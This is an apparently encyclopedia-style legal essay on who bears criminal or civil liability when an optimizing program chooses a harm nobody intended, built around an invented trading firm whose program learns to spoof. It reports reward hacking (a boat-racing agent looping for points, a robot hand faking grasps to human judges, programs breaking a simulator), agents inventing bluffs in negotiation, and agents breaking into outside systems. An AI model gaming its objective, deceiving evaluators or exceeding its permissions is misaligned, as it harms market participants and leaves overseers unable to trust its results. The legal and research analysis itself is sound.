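# Legal culpability for harm that an optimizing program chose and nobody intended

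## How a program can choose harm that nobody asked for

Most serious crimes require both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind in the person who did it. A computer program that searches for the most profitable way to trade, or the quickest way to finish a task, can arrive at a forbidden act that its builders never thought of. Courts cannot try the program, because current law does not treat it as a person. Legal culpability for this kind of harm therefore concerns whom the law may hold responsible instead (the programmer, the firm that runs the program, the company that supplied it, or possibly nobody) and what a prosecutor or victim would have to prove.

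Firms already use learning programs to trade and set prices, and in 2026 AI agents broke into outside computer systems while working on tasks people had given them.

### Search, scores and learned behaviour

For much of the twentieth century, programmers wrote explicit rules for what a program should do in each situation, and a patient reader of the rules could predict its behaviour. *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) describes how, with machine learning, engineers now specify a goal instead, and the program works out its own rules for reaching it by practising on examples.

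An *optimizer* is a procedure that searches many possible behaviours and keeps the one that scores best on a given measure. This measure, called the *objective*, might be profit, points in a game or tasks completed. The simplest optimizer generates a thousand variants, scores them all and keeps the best. In reinforcement learning, a more refined method, the program tries an action, receives a number called the *reward*, and adjusts itself so that actions followed by high rewards become more frequent. The pattern that remains after many rounds is the *learned behaviour*, which nobody wrote into the program. Saying that such a program "chose" a strategy need only mean that the search kept this strategy and dropped the others because of their scores.

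The score alone guides the program's search, so anything the engineers wanted but left out of the score has no effect on the result. Lemley and Casey describe engineers training a self-flying drone to stay inside a circle and head for its centre. The drone received positive feedback for good flights and improved for a while. Then, whenever it came near the edge, it began to turn away from the centre and fly out of the circle. The engineers took a long time to work out why. In earlier tests, each time the drone left the circle, they had switched it off and someone had carried it back inside to start again. When the drone was near the edge, leaving the circle was therefore the best way to reach the centre. The story is an anecdote from a 2014 conference talk, and Lemley and Casey knew of no earlier account in print, but researchers have documented many similar cases.

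One of the best-known cases concerns a boat-racing video game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells it in a collection of 26 such cases. Researchers trained a program on the game's own score, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. But the game also gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the targets reappeared after a while. The program learned to circle endlessly in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared, catching fire and ramming other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored 20% more on average than human players. Dharna and colleagues conclude that nobody can judge an objective just by reading it, since the loophole depended on where the targets were and on the course having a lagoon. The drone's loophole was even further removed from its objective, because it depended on a habit of the staff.

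This is usually called *reward hacking*, which means behaviour that scores well on the objective while defeating its purpose. In the cases that Dharna and colleagues collected, it takes two forms: programs satisfy the letter of the objective, or they get outside limits that researchers had taken for granted. One project on the strategy game StarCraft II produced both. The researchers rewarded their programs for damaging enemy units. Some enemies could regrow their shields, so the programs repeatedly let them recover and damaged them again. After the researchers closed that loophole, the programs found a way to break the simulator itself.

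Having people judge a program's behavior is a limited safeguard. In another of the cases, people watched video of a robot hand and judged whether it had grasped an object. The training produced a hand that hovered between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

A program can also exploit loopholes of this kind after training has ended. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking during training from a finished model's exploitation of flaws in the tasks it is given, and measures the latter in eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding. The distinction matters legally because a flawed training objective is the developer's work, whereas a flawed task may come from the user.

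### An invented trading firm

We use an invented example so that we can keep the harm the same and vary what people knew. A trading firm generates 10,000 candidate programs, runs each in a simulated market, and deploys the one with the highest simulated profit. The top three earn $1.00m, $1.04m and $1.31m a month. The winner makes its extra profit by placing large orders, and it cancels 98% of them.

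Such orders make money as follows. The program already holds some shares and places large orders to buy more, slightly below the current price. Other traders take the orders for real demand and bid the price up. The program then sells its shares at the higher price and cancels the orders. This is spoofing if whoever places the orders intends from the start to cancel them. The firm's ranking shows only profit, so people who read only the ranking don't see the cancellation rate.

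Perhaps only a few of the 10,000 candidates trade like this. *An Unethical Optimization Principle* (Beale, Battey and colleagues, 2019) shows why it is less a matter of luck than it may seem that one of them came first. In the paper, a strategy is unethical if other people may later impose a penalty for it, such as a fine or a boycott. The optimizer ranks strategies by apparent return, which leaves the penalty out. Suppose a clean strategy and an unethical one are each worth $1.0m a month, after subtracting an expected penalty of $0.3m from the unethical one. The optimizer then scores the clean strategy at $1.0m and the unethical one at $1.3m. The average advantage of unethical strategies across a whole pool may be small, but the search picks the top scorer, and even a small advantage makes an unethical strategy much more likely to score highest.

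Beale and colleagues measure the effect with an odds ratio, Υ:

Υ = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [η / (1 − η)]

Here η is the share of unethical strategies in the pool, and p is the chance that the optimizer picks one. If Υ is 10, a 5% share gives a 35% chance, and a 1% share gives a 9% chance. If 100 of the invented firm's 10,000 programs were unethical, a random draw would pick one of them 1 time in 100, while choosing by profit would pick one about 1 time in 11.

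The size of Υ depends on how returns are spread. If they follow a bell curve and the unethical strategies have any edge, in average return or in variability, Υ grows without limit as the pool grows, and p approaches certainty. If returns are fat-tailed, meaning that even a clean strategy occasionally earns an enormous amount, Υ levels off at (1 + γ)^ν, where γ is the extra variability of unethical returns and ν is a number that gets smaller as the tails get fatter. With ν at 7, Υ is about 1.4 if unethical returns vary 5% more than clean ones, and about 17 if they vary 50% more. Beale and colleagues call their model deliberately oversimplified. Its main results treat the returns of different strategies as independent, and it assumes that unethical strategies are no worse than clean ones after penalties. If cheating would not pay even without the fine, it has no advantage for the search to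 amplify.

In at least some simulated markets, cheating is profitable and programs learn to do it. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) placed a learning program in a market with about a thousand other simulated traders and rewarded it only for trading profit, less a small charge for each request to the exchange. It could buy, bid just below the market, sell, cancel, refresh its bids or wait. A version that could not cancel orders made about $400 a day. The full version learned to spoof without being steered toward it, and averaged between roughly $24,000 and $121,000 a day depending on the size of its orders. Byrd had also trained a detector on a spoofing program he wrote by hand. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored his honest trading rule 0.000, a hand-written spoofing rule 0.842, and the learned behaviour 0.755.

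*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) reports a similar result for a different kind of manipulation. The program had to begin and end each run holding no shares, so on average it could profit only through its own effect on the price. It learned to do this without any model of how the market worked, but failed when prices were too volatile. Both experiments ran in simulation, so they make the invented firm plausible but don't show that any real firm has deployed such a program.

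The example comes in four versions, which differ only in what people did and knew:

- Version A: someone at the firm wrote the objective so that it would reward this pattern.
- Version B: the objective was plain profit. An engineer saw the cancelled orders in the test results, understood them, and deployed the program anyway.
- Version C: nobody looked, although people in the trade know that profit-seeking programs can learn to do this.
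- Version D: nobody looked for the pattern because nobody could have anticipated it.

Version C describes the actual state of knowledge about spoofing fairly well. Byrd published his result in 2022, along with a remedy. He fed the detector's output back into the program, which then largely stopped spoofing and still earned about $20,000 a day. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) reviews several studies of this kind and concludes that spoofing by learning programs arises often, whether or not anyone intended it. Checking for it need not take much work either. Beale and colleagues recommend inspecting the highest-ranked strategies by hand, because the unethical ones are concentrated there, and at the invented firm a look at the order records of the top three would have been enough. Version D therefore requires us to imagine a harmful pattern that no one has yet described.

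### What a crime needs, and what the law is for

Lawyers call the act or result that a law forbids the *conduct element* (in Latin, *actus reus*). The *mental element* (*mens rea*) is the state of mind that must accompany the conduct for it to be a crime. Perjury, for example, requires a false statement under oath and a speaker who does not believe it. The four versions of the trading firm case involve the same conduct, down to each order, and differ only in the people's state of mind, which ranges from aiming at the harm in version A to having no reason to suspect it in version D. Criminal codes grade fault along roughly the same range.

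The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes a hypothetical case with the same structure in *AI and the Law* (2025). A company leaves all its messages to investors to an AI system. The system learns that false statements persuade more people to invest, and sends them without any employee reading them. English law makes it a crime to mislead investors in this way knowingly or recklessly. The company did not know of any particular statement, so a prosecutor would probably have to argue recklessness by showing that the company was aware of the risk and unreasonably took it. That argument may also fail if the risk looked remote when the company started using the system. In that case, nobody has committed the offence even though investors lost money because of false statements.

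In a civil case, the injured party typically sues and has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, whereas the state must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. Many civil wrongs also don't require a guilty mind, although some do.

Criminal and civil law have different but overlapping purposes. Criminal punishment expresses condemnation, and Weigend, in *Forms of Robot Liability*, ties it to censure, moral blame and retribution. Civil remedies mainly compensate victims by putting them back where they would have been without the wrong, though Lemley and Casey point out that courts also use these remedies to punish and to take away gains that a defendant should not keep. Both branches are meant to deter, but Lemley and Casey observe that a sanction can influence a program only if someone writes it into the program's algorithm. The threat therefore has to reach the people who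 write the objective, and they can account only for harms they have thought of.

Version D is awkward for all of these purposes. The other traders lose as much as in version A, so the case for compensation is just as strong, and the firm still earns its extra $0.27m a month over the runner-up. But there is no one to condemn. Deterrence is harder to judge, because a threat cannot make an engineer remove a pattern she cannot imagine, but it might make the firm test for longer or keep the program out of live markets.

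The Law Commission calls this worry a "liability gap", a situation in which "no natural or legal person is liable for the harms caused by" an AI system, or for its other conduct. A natural person is a human being, and a legal person is a body, such as a company, that can sue and be sued. AI systems are currently neither. Weigend, who writes of a "responsibility gap", gives two reasons why it may not be possible to trace harm to one person's fault. First, many people in several organisations contribute to a finished system, so it can be hard to find the source of a defect, let alone the person at fault. Second, a system that learns can behave unforeseeably even when its makers did everything they could to avoid harm.

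How often version D occurs depends partly on how one describes the harm. The Law Commission imagines a thoroughly tested household robot that injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can establish. English negligence law does not require the exact mechanism to be foreseeable, only that a robot moving around a home might hurt a child somehow. By that reasoning, almost any harm from a learning program is foreseeable in general terms. As the Commission puts it, "with AI, unexpected outcomes are expected". The trading firm's harm could also be foreseeable if it is described as "some form of manipulation" rather than as this particular pattern of orders. The victim may still lose, because a firm that took every reasonable precaution has broken no duty, however foreseeable the harm was.

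The Law Commission notes that people and companies already do plenty of harm without incurring liability, and that a gap in liability matters only if it defeats the purposes for which the law imposes it. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, issued a legal statement on the subject. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce concluded that existing rules on contract, negligence and defective products can largely cope without a special regime for AI. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) reports that the Taskforce also thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm, so the victim in a version D case would have to claim against someone else. The statement covers private law and harm that nobody caused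 deliberately, and does not address when anyone commits a crime.

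## The mental states of the people who build and use the program

The most direct way to prosecute this kind of harm is to charge someone who built, selected or launched the program. The prosecutor then has to show what that person wanted, knew or ignored. Legal systems divide these states of mind differently. The best-known American scheme comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that this part of the Code is aimed mainly at legislatures and urges them to replace vague older words such as "maliciously" with four defined terms. Many states did so. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability*, for example, follows the Code closely but uses "intentionally" instead of "purposely".

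### The four levels of fault

Section 2.02 of the Code words purpose and knowledge differently depending on whether they concern the person's conduct, the surrounding circumstances or the result. Recklessness and negligence have a single definition each. For results, the four levels come to this:

- Purpose: causing the result is the person's conscious object.
- Knowledge: the person is aware that the result is practically certain to follow.
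- Recklessness: the person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of the result, and this is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave.
- Negligence: the person fails to notice a risk of that kind, and the failure is a gross deviation from reasonable care. Ordinary carelessness, which can be enough in a civil case, is not enough here.

To apply these to the trading firm, suppose a statute makes it a crime to cause a false impression of demand in a market. (Real laws on market manipulation are more complicated.) The outcome depends on the level of fault the legislature chose for the offence. Version C has two rows because a particular engineer may not have known of a risk that people in the trade know about.

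| Version | Purpose required | Knowledge required | Recklessness required | Negligence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: objective written to reward the pattern | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| B: engineer understood the pattern and deployed | Arguable | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| C: nobody looked, engineer aware of the risk | Not guilty | Not guilty | Probably guilty | Probably guilty |
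| C: nobody looked, engineer unaware of the risk | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Probably guilty |
| D: nobody could have anticipated it | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

In version A, the guilty person is whoever wrote the objective. He wanted the false impression, and under the Code a higher level of fault satisfies a requirement for a lower one. In *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, Sachoulidou doubts that such cases are as easy as many authors suppose. She argues that intention always includes some foresight of the likely result, and that someone who does not understand how a system works cannot be sure, or even think it strongly likely, that it will serve his plan. Her objection matters less under the Code, where purpose depends on what a person is trying to bring about, not on how confident he is of success. Colleagues who launched the program without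 knowing why he had written the objective that way do not share his guilt.

The engineer in version B had seen the cancelled orders in the test results and understood them, so she was practically certain that the program would do the same in a live market, which amounts to knowledge. She may also have acted with purpose. If she picked this program for its extra $0.27m a month and knew that the fake orders produced the money, a prosecutor could argue that she adopted them as her means. People ordinarily intend their means as well as their ends. She would reply that the search picked the means and that she only put up with them. It is hard to say which argument would win.

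Her belief that the pattern was legal would not be a defense, because the Code does not normally require knowledge of illegality. A mistake about the facts would help her more. Honest traders also cancel orders when prices move, and if she thought the program was doing the same, she did not know that it was creating a false impression. The case would also be weaker if her role were split between a tester who understood the pattern and a manager who launched the program without knowing about it.

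In version C, an engineer who had read Byrd's spoofing experiment and launched the most profitable program without checking it was conscious of a risk. Whether that risk was substantial and unjustifiable depends on how likely the program was to cheat and how much work a check would have taken. At the invented firm, choosing by profit picks a program that cheats about 1 time in 11, and checking three sets of order records would have exposed it. Leaving that risk in place to save so little work looks unjustifiable, but a jury would still have to find that doing so was a gross deviation, and might be reluctant to if every other firm did the same.

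The engineer who had never heard of the problem is negligent at most. When a statute does not name a level of fault, the Code requires the prosecutor to prove at least recklessness, so she is guilty only if the statute expressly makes negligence enough.

In version D even negligence is missing. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) gives another example. A program that buys class materials for new Harvard students learns from their online discussions of engineering projects and starts ordering radioactive material on the dark web. It has the material sent to student housing, and students die. The programmers and the university took reasonable care and could not have foreseen this, so no one has committed a crime. Sachoulidou describes a doctrine with the same result, *permissible risk*, under which the law tolerates whatever risk remains after people have taken all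 proper precautions, because the activity benefits society. She adds that the victim may then have to bear the harm without redress.

### "I knew optimizers sometimes find such things"

Suppose the better-informed engineer in version C makes this admission to investigators. Several doctrines treat people as more seriously at fault for a harm they did not aim at, and the admission has a different effect under each.

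Under the English test from *R v Woollin*, decided by the House of Lords in 1998, foresight can amount to intention. Woollin had killed his baby son by throwing him onto a hard surface, and the prosecution did not contend that he wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. In such a case, a jury may find intention only if it is sure that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant realised this. The engineer's admission fails the test because "sometimes" falls well short of virtual certainty. The engineer in version B would meet it if the courts applied this rule from murder cases to market offences, but the jury would still be free not to find intention. In *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), the Court of Appeal treated virtual certainty as evidence of intention rather than its definition, though it thought there was little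 difference in practice. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, reports a similar proposal for war crimes, which would let a court infer intent if the user of an AI system was practically or virtually certain of the unlawful result.

Many civil-law countries, including Germany and Greece, recognise a weaker form of intention known as *dolus eventualis*. In the usual formulation, a person has it if she sees the harm as a real possibility and accepts it. If she sees the possibility but trusts that the harm will not happen, she is only negligent. Sachoulidou calls the two ingredients knowledge and will. The admission is evidence of some knowledge but not of will. An engineer who thought "if it cheats, we keep the money" has accepted the harm, while one who thought "our programs have always been clean" has not, although both saw the same risk.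 Under *dolus eventualis*, the first engineer would be guilty of an intentional crime for what the Code would class as recklessness. Sachoulidou also cites the legal scholar Susanne Beck, who doubts that an abstract awareness of possible damage is enough for intent.

*Wilful blindness* is a way of proving knowledge against someone who avoided finding out. The US Supreme Court set out its test in *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011), a civil patent case in which a company had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The test requires that the defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The admission meets neither requirement, because "sometimes" does not mean "highly probable" and merely failing to look is not a deliberate step. It would be different if the engineer had told the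 testers to drop the cancellation figures from their report because she suspected what they would show. Under the *Model Penal Code*, awareness of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowledge of it unless the person actually believes the opposite. The Code does not require deliberate avoidance, but "sometimes" still falls short of a high probability.

Gervais and Nay extend wilful blindness in *The Phantom Agent*, arguing that courts may infer the required state of mind when people deploy an opaque system in a high-risk setting and decline to test how it behaves under stress, although they could. That inference seems too quick under *Global-Tech*. A firm that never tests anything because testing is expensive has not avoided learning a particular fact that it already suspected. It may well be reckless, but the Supreme Court deliberately kept recklessness separate from wilful blindness.

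The admission is most damaging on the question of recklessness. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to some newspapers behind a shop and left them burning under a plastic bin, expecting the fire to go out by itself. It spread to the shop and caused about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions, holding that a person is reckless about a result only if he is aware of a risk that it will occur and, in the circumstances known to him, it is unreasonable to take that risk. Under the previous English rule, which dated from 1981, a person who gave no thought to an obvious risk could also be reckless, and that rule might have covered even the engineer who had never heard of the problem. *R v G* protects her but not her colleague, whose admission concedes awareness of a risk. Unlike the Code's definition, the English test does not require the risk to be substantial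 or the deviation gross, so the case would depend on whether launching the program unchecked was unreasonable.

### Knowing the tendency and knowing the act

The admission is weak evidence of anything above recklessness mainly because it is so general. An engineer might know only that optimizers sometimes find harmful strategies. She might know, more specifically, that profit-seeking trading programs often learn to spoof, or that this program cancels 98% of its large orders. In principle she might even know that the order it placed at 10.14 this morning is fake. Knowledge does not have to be that detailed. A factory manager who knows that a pipe is discharging poison into a river need not know which fish will die. Similarly, if the engineer in version B understands what the 98% figure means, it is enough to make her practically certain of the result.

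The problem is harder when an offence concerns one particular act. In the Law Commission's example of a system that misleads investors, the company knows that the system is sending messages but does not know of any particular false one. Suppose its director learns that 5% of the messages are false. If the system sends 1,000 messages, she can be practically certain that some are false, but the probability that any given message is false is only 5%. Whether she "knows" depends on whether the charge covers one message or the whole campaign.

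Prosecutors can't always add up risks in this way. A company that builds enough skyscrapers can be practically certain that a worker will eventually die on one of them, yet few people would call the death a knowing killing. One explanation is that the Code's definition of knowledge, unlike its definition of recklessness, doesn't require the risk to be unjustifiable. If small risks added up to knowledge, people who ran large but worthwhile projects with every precaution would be at greater fault than someone who took a single stupid risk. The director looks worse than the builder because nothing justifies the false messages, but that lack of justification supports a finding of recklessness rather than knowledge.

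A culpable mental state is much easier to prove when the person knew that the same system had made the same kind of error before. Coco imagines a general who knows that an autonomous weapon has mistaken civilians for fighters before, deploys it in a city anyway, and sees it destroy a school. The general's recklessness is not hard to establish, but whether recklessness is enough for a conviction depends on the court. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for the crime of attacking civilians, whereas the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge.

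Gervais and Nay try to provide evidence about AI agents in general. In one experiment, they told an agent to build a small web server and repeatedly obstructed it with missing components, denied file permissions and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, it never switched to a different goal and rarely just repeated a failed command. In a second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They regularly invented budget ceilings and cost constraints, although nobody had told them to bluff. Gervais and Nay conclude that people who deploy such agents will find it increasingly hard to deny that they knew of the risk, and that negligence may in time apply only to risks that nobody has yet documented.

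The server experiment adds little to "optimizers sometimes find such things", because the obstacles were technical faults, not legal limits. The negotiations are more relevant, since a company that lets such an agent bargain on its behalf should expect it to make false statements. But published evidence shows recklessness only in people who knew about it. For everyone else, it helps to show negligence, because it bears on what they should have known.

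### The gap between deployment and the act

Criminal law normally requires the guilty state of mind to coincide with the forbidden act. An engineer might launch a program in March, and it might place fake orders in June, when she is on holiday and not thinking about it.

For many offences this is less of a problem than it looks. Under the *Model Penal Code*, an act is a bodily movement, and liability requires conduct that includes a voluntary act. The program's orders are not bodily movements, so the relevant act is the launch, and the orders are its results. Similarly, someone who posts a parcel bomb must have the intention when he posts it, not when it explodes. The same reasoning can apply to people who intend no harm. In *People v Decina* (1956), a driver who knew that he had epilepsy had a seizure at the wheel and killed four children. A seizure is not a voluntary act, but New York's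 highest court allowed the prosecution to go ahead because he had chosen to drive alone while knowing that a seizure might come. He could not have known when it would come, just as the engineer in version C could not have known which orders would be fake.

This solution works for offences that consist of causing a result, but less well for offences that tie a state of mind to the act itself, such as placing an order that one intends to cancel or making a statement that one knows to be false. In version A, one can say that the writer of the objective formed the intention in advance and used a machine to carry it out. In version C, nobody had that intention in March or formed it later. Being reckless at launch is not the same as intending to cancel an order when the program places it. Some programs also keep learning after launch, so even an engineer who studied the test results in March may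 not know what the program is doing by June.

The firm may also notice the pattern only later, say after a month, and leave the program running. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson, because he had created the danger and did nothing about it once he knew. Under the Code, a failure to act counts only if the offence itself or some other law imposes a duty to act. Coco takes the same view of a user who realises that an AI system is causing unlawful harm, has a duty to stop it and chooses not to. Sachoulidou adds that a supervisor can be at fault only if he really can control what happens next, and that a person who passively watches an automated system may have too little time to step in.

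### Hallevy's three models

Hallevy's *I, Robot* (2010) proposed three ways of applying criminal law to intelligent machines, which later writers use as a starting point. The first treats the program as an *innocent agent*. If an adult gets a small child to deliver drugs, the law treats the adult as the offender and the child as his instrument. Hallevy applies this to a programmer who designs a factory robot to burn the factory down at night, and to an owner who orders a household robot to attack intruders. Under this model, the machine's conduct counts as the person's own, and the person must have the mental state the offence requires.

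Abbott and Sarch point out that innocent agency requires the person to intend the prohibited result, or at least to know that the agent will cause it. The doctrine therefore covers version A and probably version B, but not C or D. Hallevy limits it further, saying that the model does not fit if nobody designed the software to commit the offence, or if the machine decides to commit it based on its own accumulated experience. These two limits can conflict in version A, where someone designed the objective to produce spoofing but the program learned from experience how to do it. It would be odd to let the designer off for that reason, since someone who trains a dog to bite is responsible for the bites even though the dog picks the moment.

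Coco doubts that the doctrine is needed. Committing a crime "through another person" requires another person, and an AI system "*is* an instrument", so the human is the direct offender, as if he had pulled a trigger. Coco adds that the choice makes little difference, since the human is guilty as a perpetrator either way.

Hallevy bases his second model on the rule of *natural and probable consequences*, which courts developed for accomplices. If one person helps another commit a theft and the thief also kills someone, the helper can be guilty of the killing too, provided it was a foreseeable consequence of the theft. Hallevy applies the rule to two situations. In the first, the programmer had no criminal plan. Hallevy's example is an autopilot that has been instructed to protect its mission and kills the pilot when he tries to turn back because of a storm. If the programmer should have foreseen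 this, he is guilty of negligent homicide, where that offence exists, but not of murder. In the second, the programmer planned a crime and the machine went further, as when a robot built to rob a bank kills someone who resists. Hallevy would convict the programmer of the killing as if he had done it knowingly and wilfully.

Abbott and Sarch call the label odd, because the accomplice rule normally applies only to someone who already intended another person's crime. Without an intended crime, Hallevy's model adds nothing to ordinary negligence. The firm in version C would be guilty only if negligent manipulation were an offence.

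The bank robbery is more controversial. Hallevy accepts that negligence can be enough under his model even when the offence requires a different state of mind. The programmer might thus be guilty of murder because he should have foreseen a death, although a person who killed directly with the same state of mind would be guilty of a lesser crime. Critics made the same objection to the original rule, arguing that it convicts people of an offence without the fault that defines it. The *Model Penal Code* omits the rule. California, where some of the cases Hallevy relies on were decided, abolished it for murder in 2018. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court abandoned a similar English rule and held that foreseeing an accomplice's further crime is only evidence of intending it. The second model therefore depends on a doctrine that has lost support since Hallevy wrote.

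Abbott and Sarch would keep something like it for people who set out to commit a crime. They imagine hackers who use an AI system to drain a fund of currency and unforeseeably bring down an electrical grid. They suggest a new offence called Causing Harm Through Criminal Uses of AI, which would require fault for the theft but none for the further damage. They model it on felony murder, under which a burglar can be guilty of murder if the householder dies of fright. They cite a theory that justifies such rules when the basic crime typically carries a risk of the more serious harm. By that standard their example looks doubtful, since stealing currency does not usually endanger the power supply. The offence also would not cover versions C and D, where nobody set out to commit a crime.

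Hallevy's third model, *direct liability*, would convict the program itself. It depends on whether a program's behaviour can count as intent at all.

### Punishing the risk taken at deployment

An *endangerment offence*, such as drunk driving, punishes someone for creating a risk, whether or not any harm follows. The *Model Penal Code* has a general offence of recklessly endangering another person, but it covers only danger of death or serious injury, so a trading program would fall outside it.

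In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay argue that legislatures could write similar offences for deploying inadequately controlled AI systems. They base this on their account of recklessness, in which the blameworthy choice is releasing a powerful system into a high-risk field without adequate safeguards. If that choice is itself the crime, the state of mind and the act coincide, and the prosecutor doesn't have to show that the engineer foresaw a particular harm. Sachoulidou notes the further advantage that the prosecutor no longer has to prove that one person's mistake caused the harm.

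Abbott and Sarch make a related proposal, an AI Abuse Act that would criminalise malicious or reckless uses of AI and might also cover failures to design, test and monitor systems responsibly. But they reject a broad crime of building systems that might foreseeably cause some kind of serious harm. Every technology carries such a risk, and they think most early developers of the internet would probably have been guilty. Sachoulidou worries that endangerment offences could discourage the development of systems that learn, and that legislators might criminalise too much. She also doubts that most EU countries have the technical knowledge to draft such offences well, since few produce AI systems. Gervais and Nay themselves want the offences confined to high-risk settings and regard criminal law as a backstop to civil liability and regulation.

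A narrow offence avoids some of these objections. Suppose it were a crime to launch a trading program selected for profit without first inspecting its order records. The firm in version C would be guilty, but the firm in version D would not, because it made the inspection and found nothing recognisable. On the earlier figures, about ten out of eleven firms that skipped the inspection would have launched a clean program and harmed nobody, yet they would be as guilty as the eleventh. Drunk driving laws work the same way, but the penalty has to match the risk that all eleven took, so it would be lower than the penalty for deliberate manipulation. The drawback is that a narrow rule covers only a danger that someone has already described. A rule requiring "adequate safeguards" would cover more, but engineers would find it harder to know in advance what it required.

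## Whether the program's own behaviour can count as intent

In versions C and D of the trading firm example, nobody intended the fake orders. Under Hallevy's third model, a court would look for the missing intent in the program itself. The court would not have to believe that the program is conscious. Courts cannot observe a person's intentions, so they infer them from what the person did, said and knew. Under the behavioural proposal, which uses the same kind of inference, a program intends an outcome if its behaviour is organised around bringing it about.

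Whether a program's behaviour can count as intent matters even though no court can convict a program, because some acts are illegal only if someone does them with a particular intention. Spoofing, for example, means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. If nobody at the firm intended to cancel the orders and a program cannot intend anything, then nobody has spoofed, however many fake orders reached the market. If intent were defined by behaviour, a regulator could at least say that spoofing took place, and the firm could test for it before launching the program. The definition would not settle who should be held responsible.

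Gervais and Nay argue that the law already uses intent to allocate responsibility, not to describe someone's inner life. In one of their examples, *Lucy v Zehmer* (1954), a man signed a contract to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the contract because his words and conduct had given the buyer good reason to think he was serious. This approach works well for contracts but less well for crimes. If Zehmer had been charged with a crime that requires intent, proof that he was joking could have been a defence. In a criminal trial, a person's behaviour is evidence of a state of mind, and the defendant can offer other evidence against it, but with a program there would be nothing beyond the behaviour.

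### Direct and oblique intent for programs

One set of definitions for self-taught programs stays close to the criminal law of England and other common-law countries. A program *directly intends* a result if four conditions hold when it acts:

- It could have done something else.
- It can observe or infer the result.
- By its own estimate, the action can cause the result.
- The result is its aim.

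The result does not have to be likely. An assassin who fires from very far away intends to kill even if he expects to miss. The third condition uses the program's own estimate because criminal intent depends on what the defendant believed, not on what a reasonable person would have believed.

The word "aim" seems to imply a mind, so the definitions give it a counterfactual test. A result is the program's aim if the program would choose a different action when the original one could not produce that result. Necessary steps towards an aim also count as intended, as they do for people. In a 1960 English case, a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official.

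A program *obliquely intends* a side effect if it directly intends something else and estimates that the side effect is almost certain to come with it. The side effect only has to be almost certain if the aim succeeds. A man who puts an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect the insurance obliquely intends the passengers' deaths, because they will almost certainly die if the bomb goes off. Under the *Model Penal Code* he might not act with knowledge, because the bomb will probably fail. The definition excludes a result that is the opposite of the aim, so a surgical robot that operates on a patient who would otherwise die does not intend the patient's death, even if the operation is very unlikely to succeed.

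Whether something is a means or a side effect can depend on fine details. A video site might train a program to maximise viewing time, and the program might learn to show upsetting videos. If viewers stay because they are upset, the program directly intends their distress as a means. If they stay for some other reason, and distress almost always comes with it, the program intends the distress only obliquely.

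### The counterfactual test at the trading firm

Suppose cancelled orders did not move the price. The winning strategy could no longer sell at an inflated price, so its monthly profit would fall from $1.31m to, say, $0.90m, and the optimizer would pick the runner-up. The winner's orders and cancellations also put a load on the exchange's computers, but removing that load would not change the ranking.

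| Monthly profit | As things are | Cancelled orders do not move the price | Cancelled orders put no load on the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third place | $1.00m | $1.00m | $1.00m |
| Runner-up | $1.04m | $1.04m | $1.04m |
| Winner | $1.31m | $0.90m | $1.31m |
| Optimizer picks | Winner | Runner-up | Winner |

The optimizer therefore selected the strategy for its effect on the price, while the load on the exchange is a side effect, which the program could intend only obliquely. The cancellations also pass the test. If the exchange did not allow them, the program would have to buy the shares it had placed sham orders for, and the strategy would stop being profitable. Byrd's simulated program earned far less when it could not cancel. The 98% cancellation rate does not prove this by itself, since honest traders cancel orders too.

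One weakness of the test is that its result depends on how much the other candidates earned. If the runner-up had earned only $0.85m, the winner would still have come first with the $0.90m it earned without the price movement. The test would then imply that the price movement was not an aim, although it brought in $0.41m a month. A better test, which does not depend on the other candidates, compares the winning strategy with the same strategy minus the large orders. If those orders could not move the price, they would earn nothing, and the optimizer would drop them if they cost anything to place.

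The test also shows what the search selected for, which is not quite the same as what the finished program aims at. Abbott and Sarch suggest a different test for the finished program, based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention. Someone who intends an outcome tracks whether he is succeeding and adjusts what he does. Under this test, a self-driving car would have the purpose of hitting a pedestrian if it monitored its surroundings for ways to make a collision more likely and was disposed to use them. They would attribute knowledge in a similar way, for instance if a program acts as though a fact were practically certain and revises its plans when it learns that it is not.

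A trading program that tries a larger fake order when the first one fails would pass the test for purpose, but one that repeats the same pattern whether or not it works would probably fail, even though the search selected that pattern for its effect on the price.

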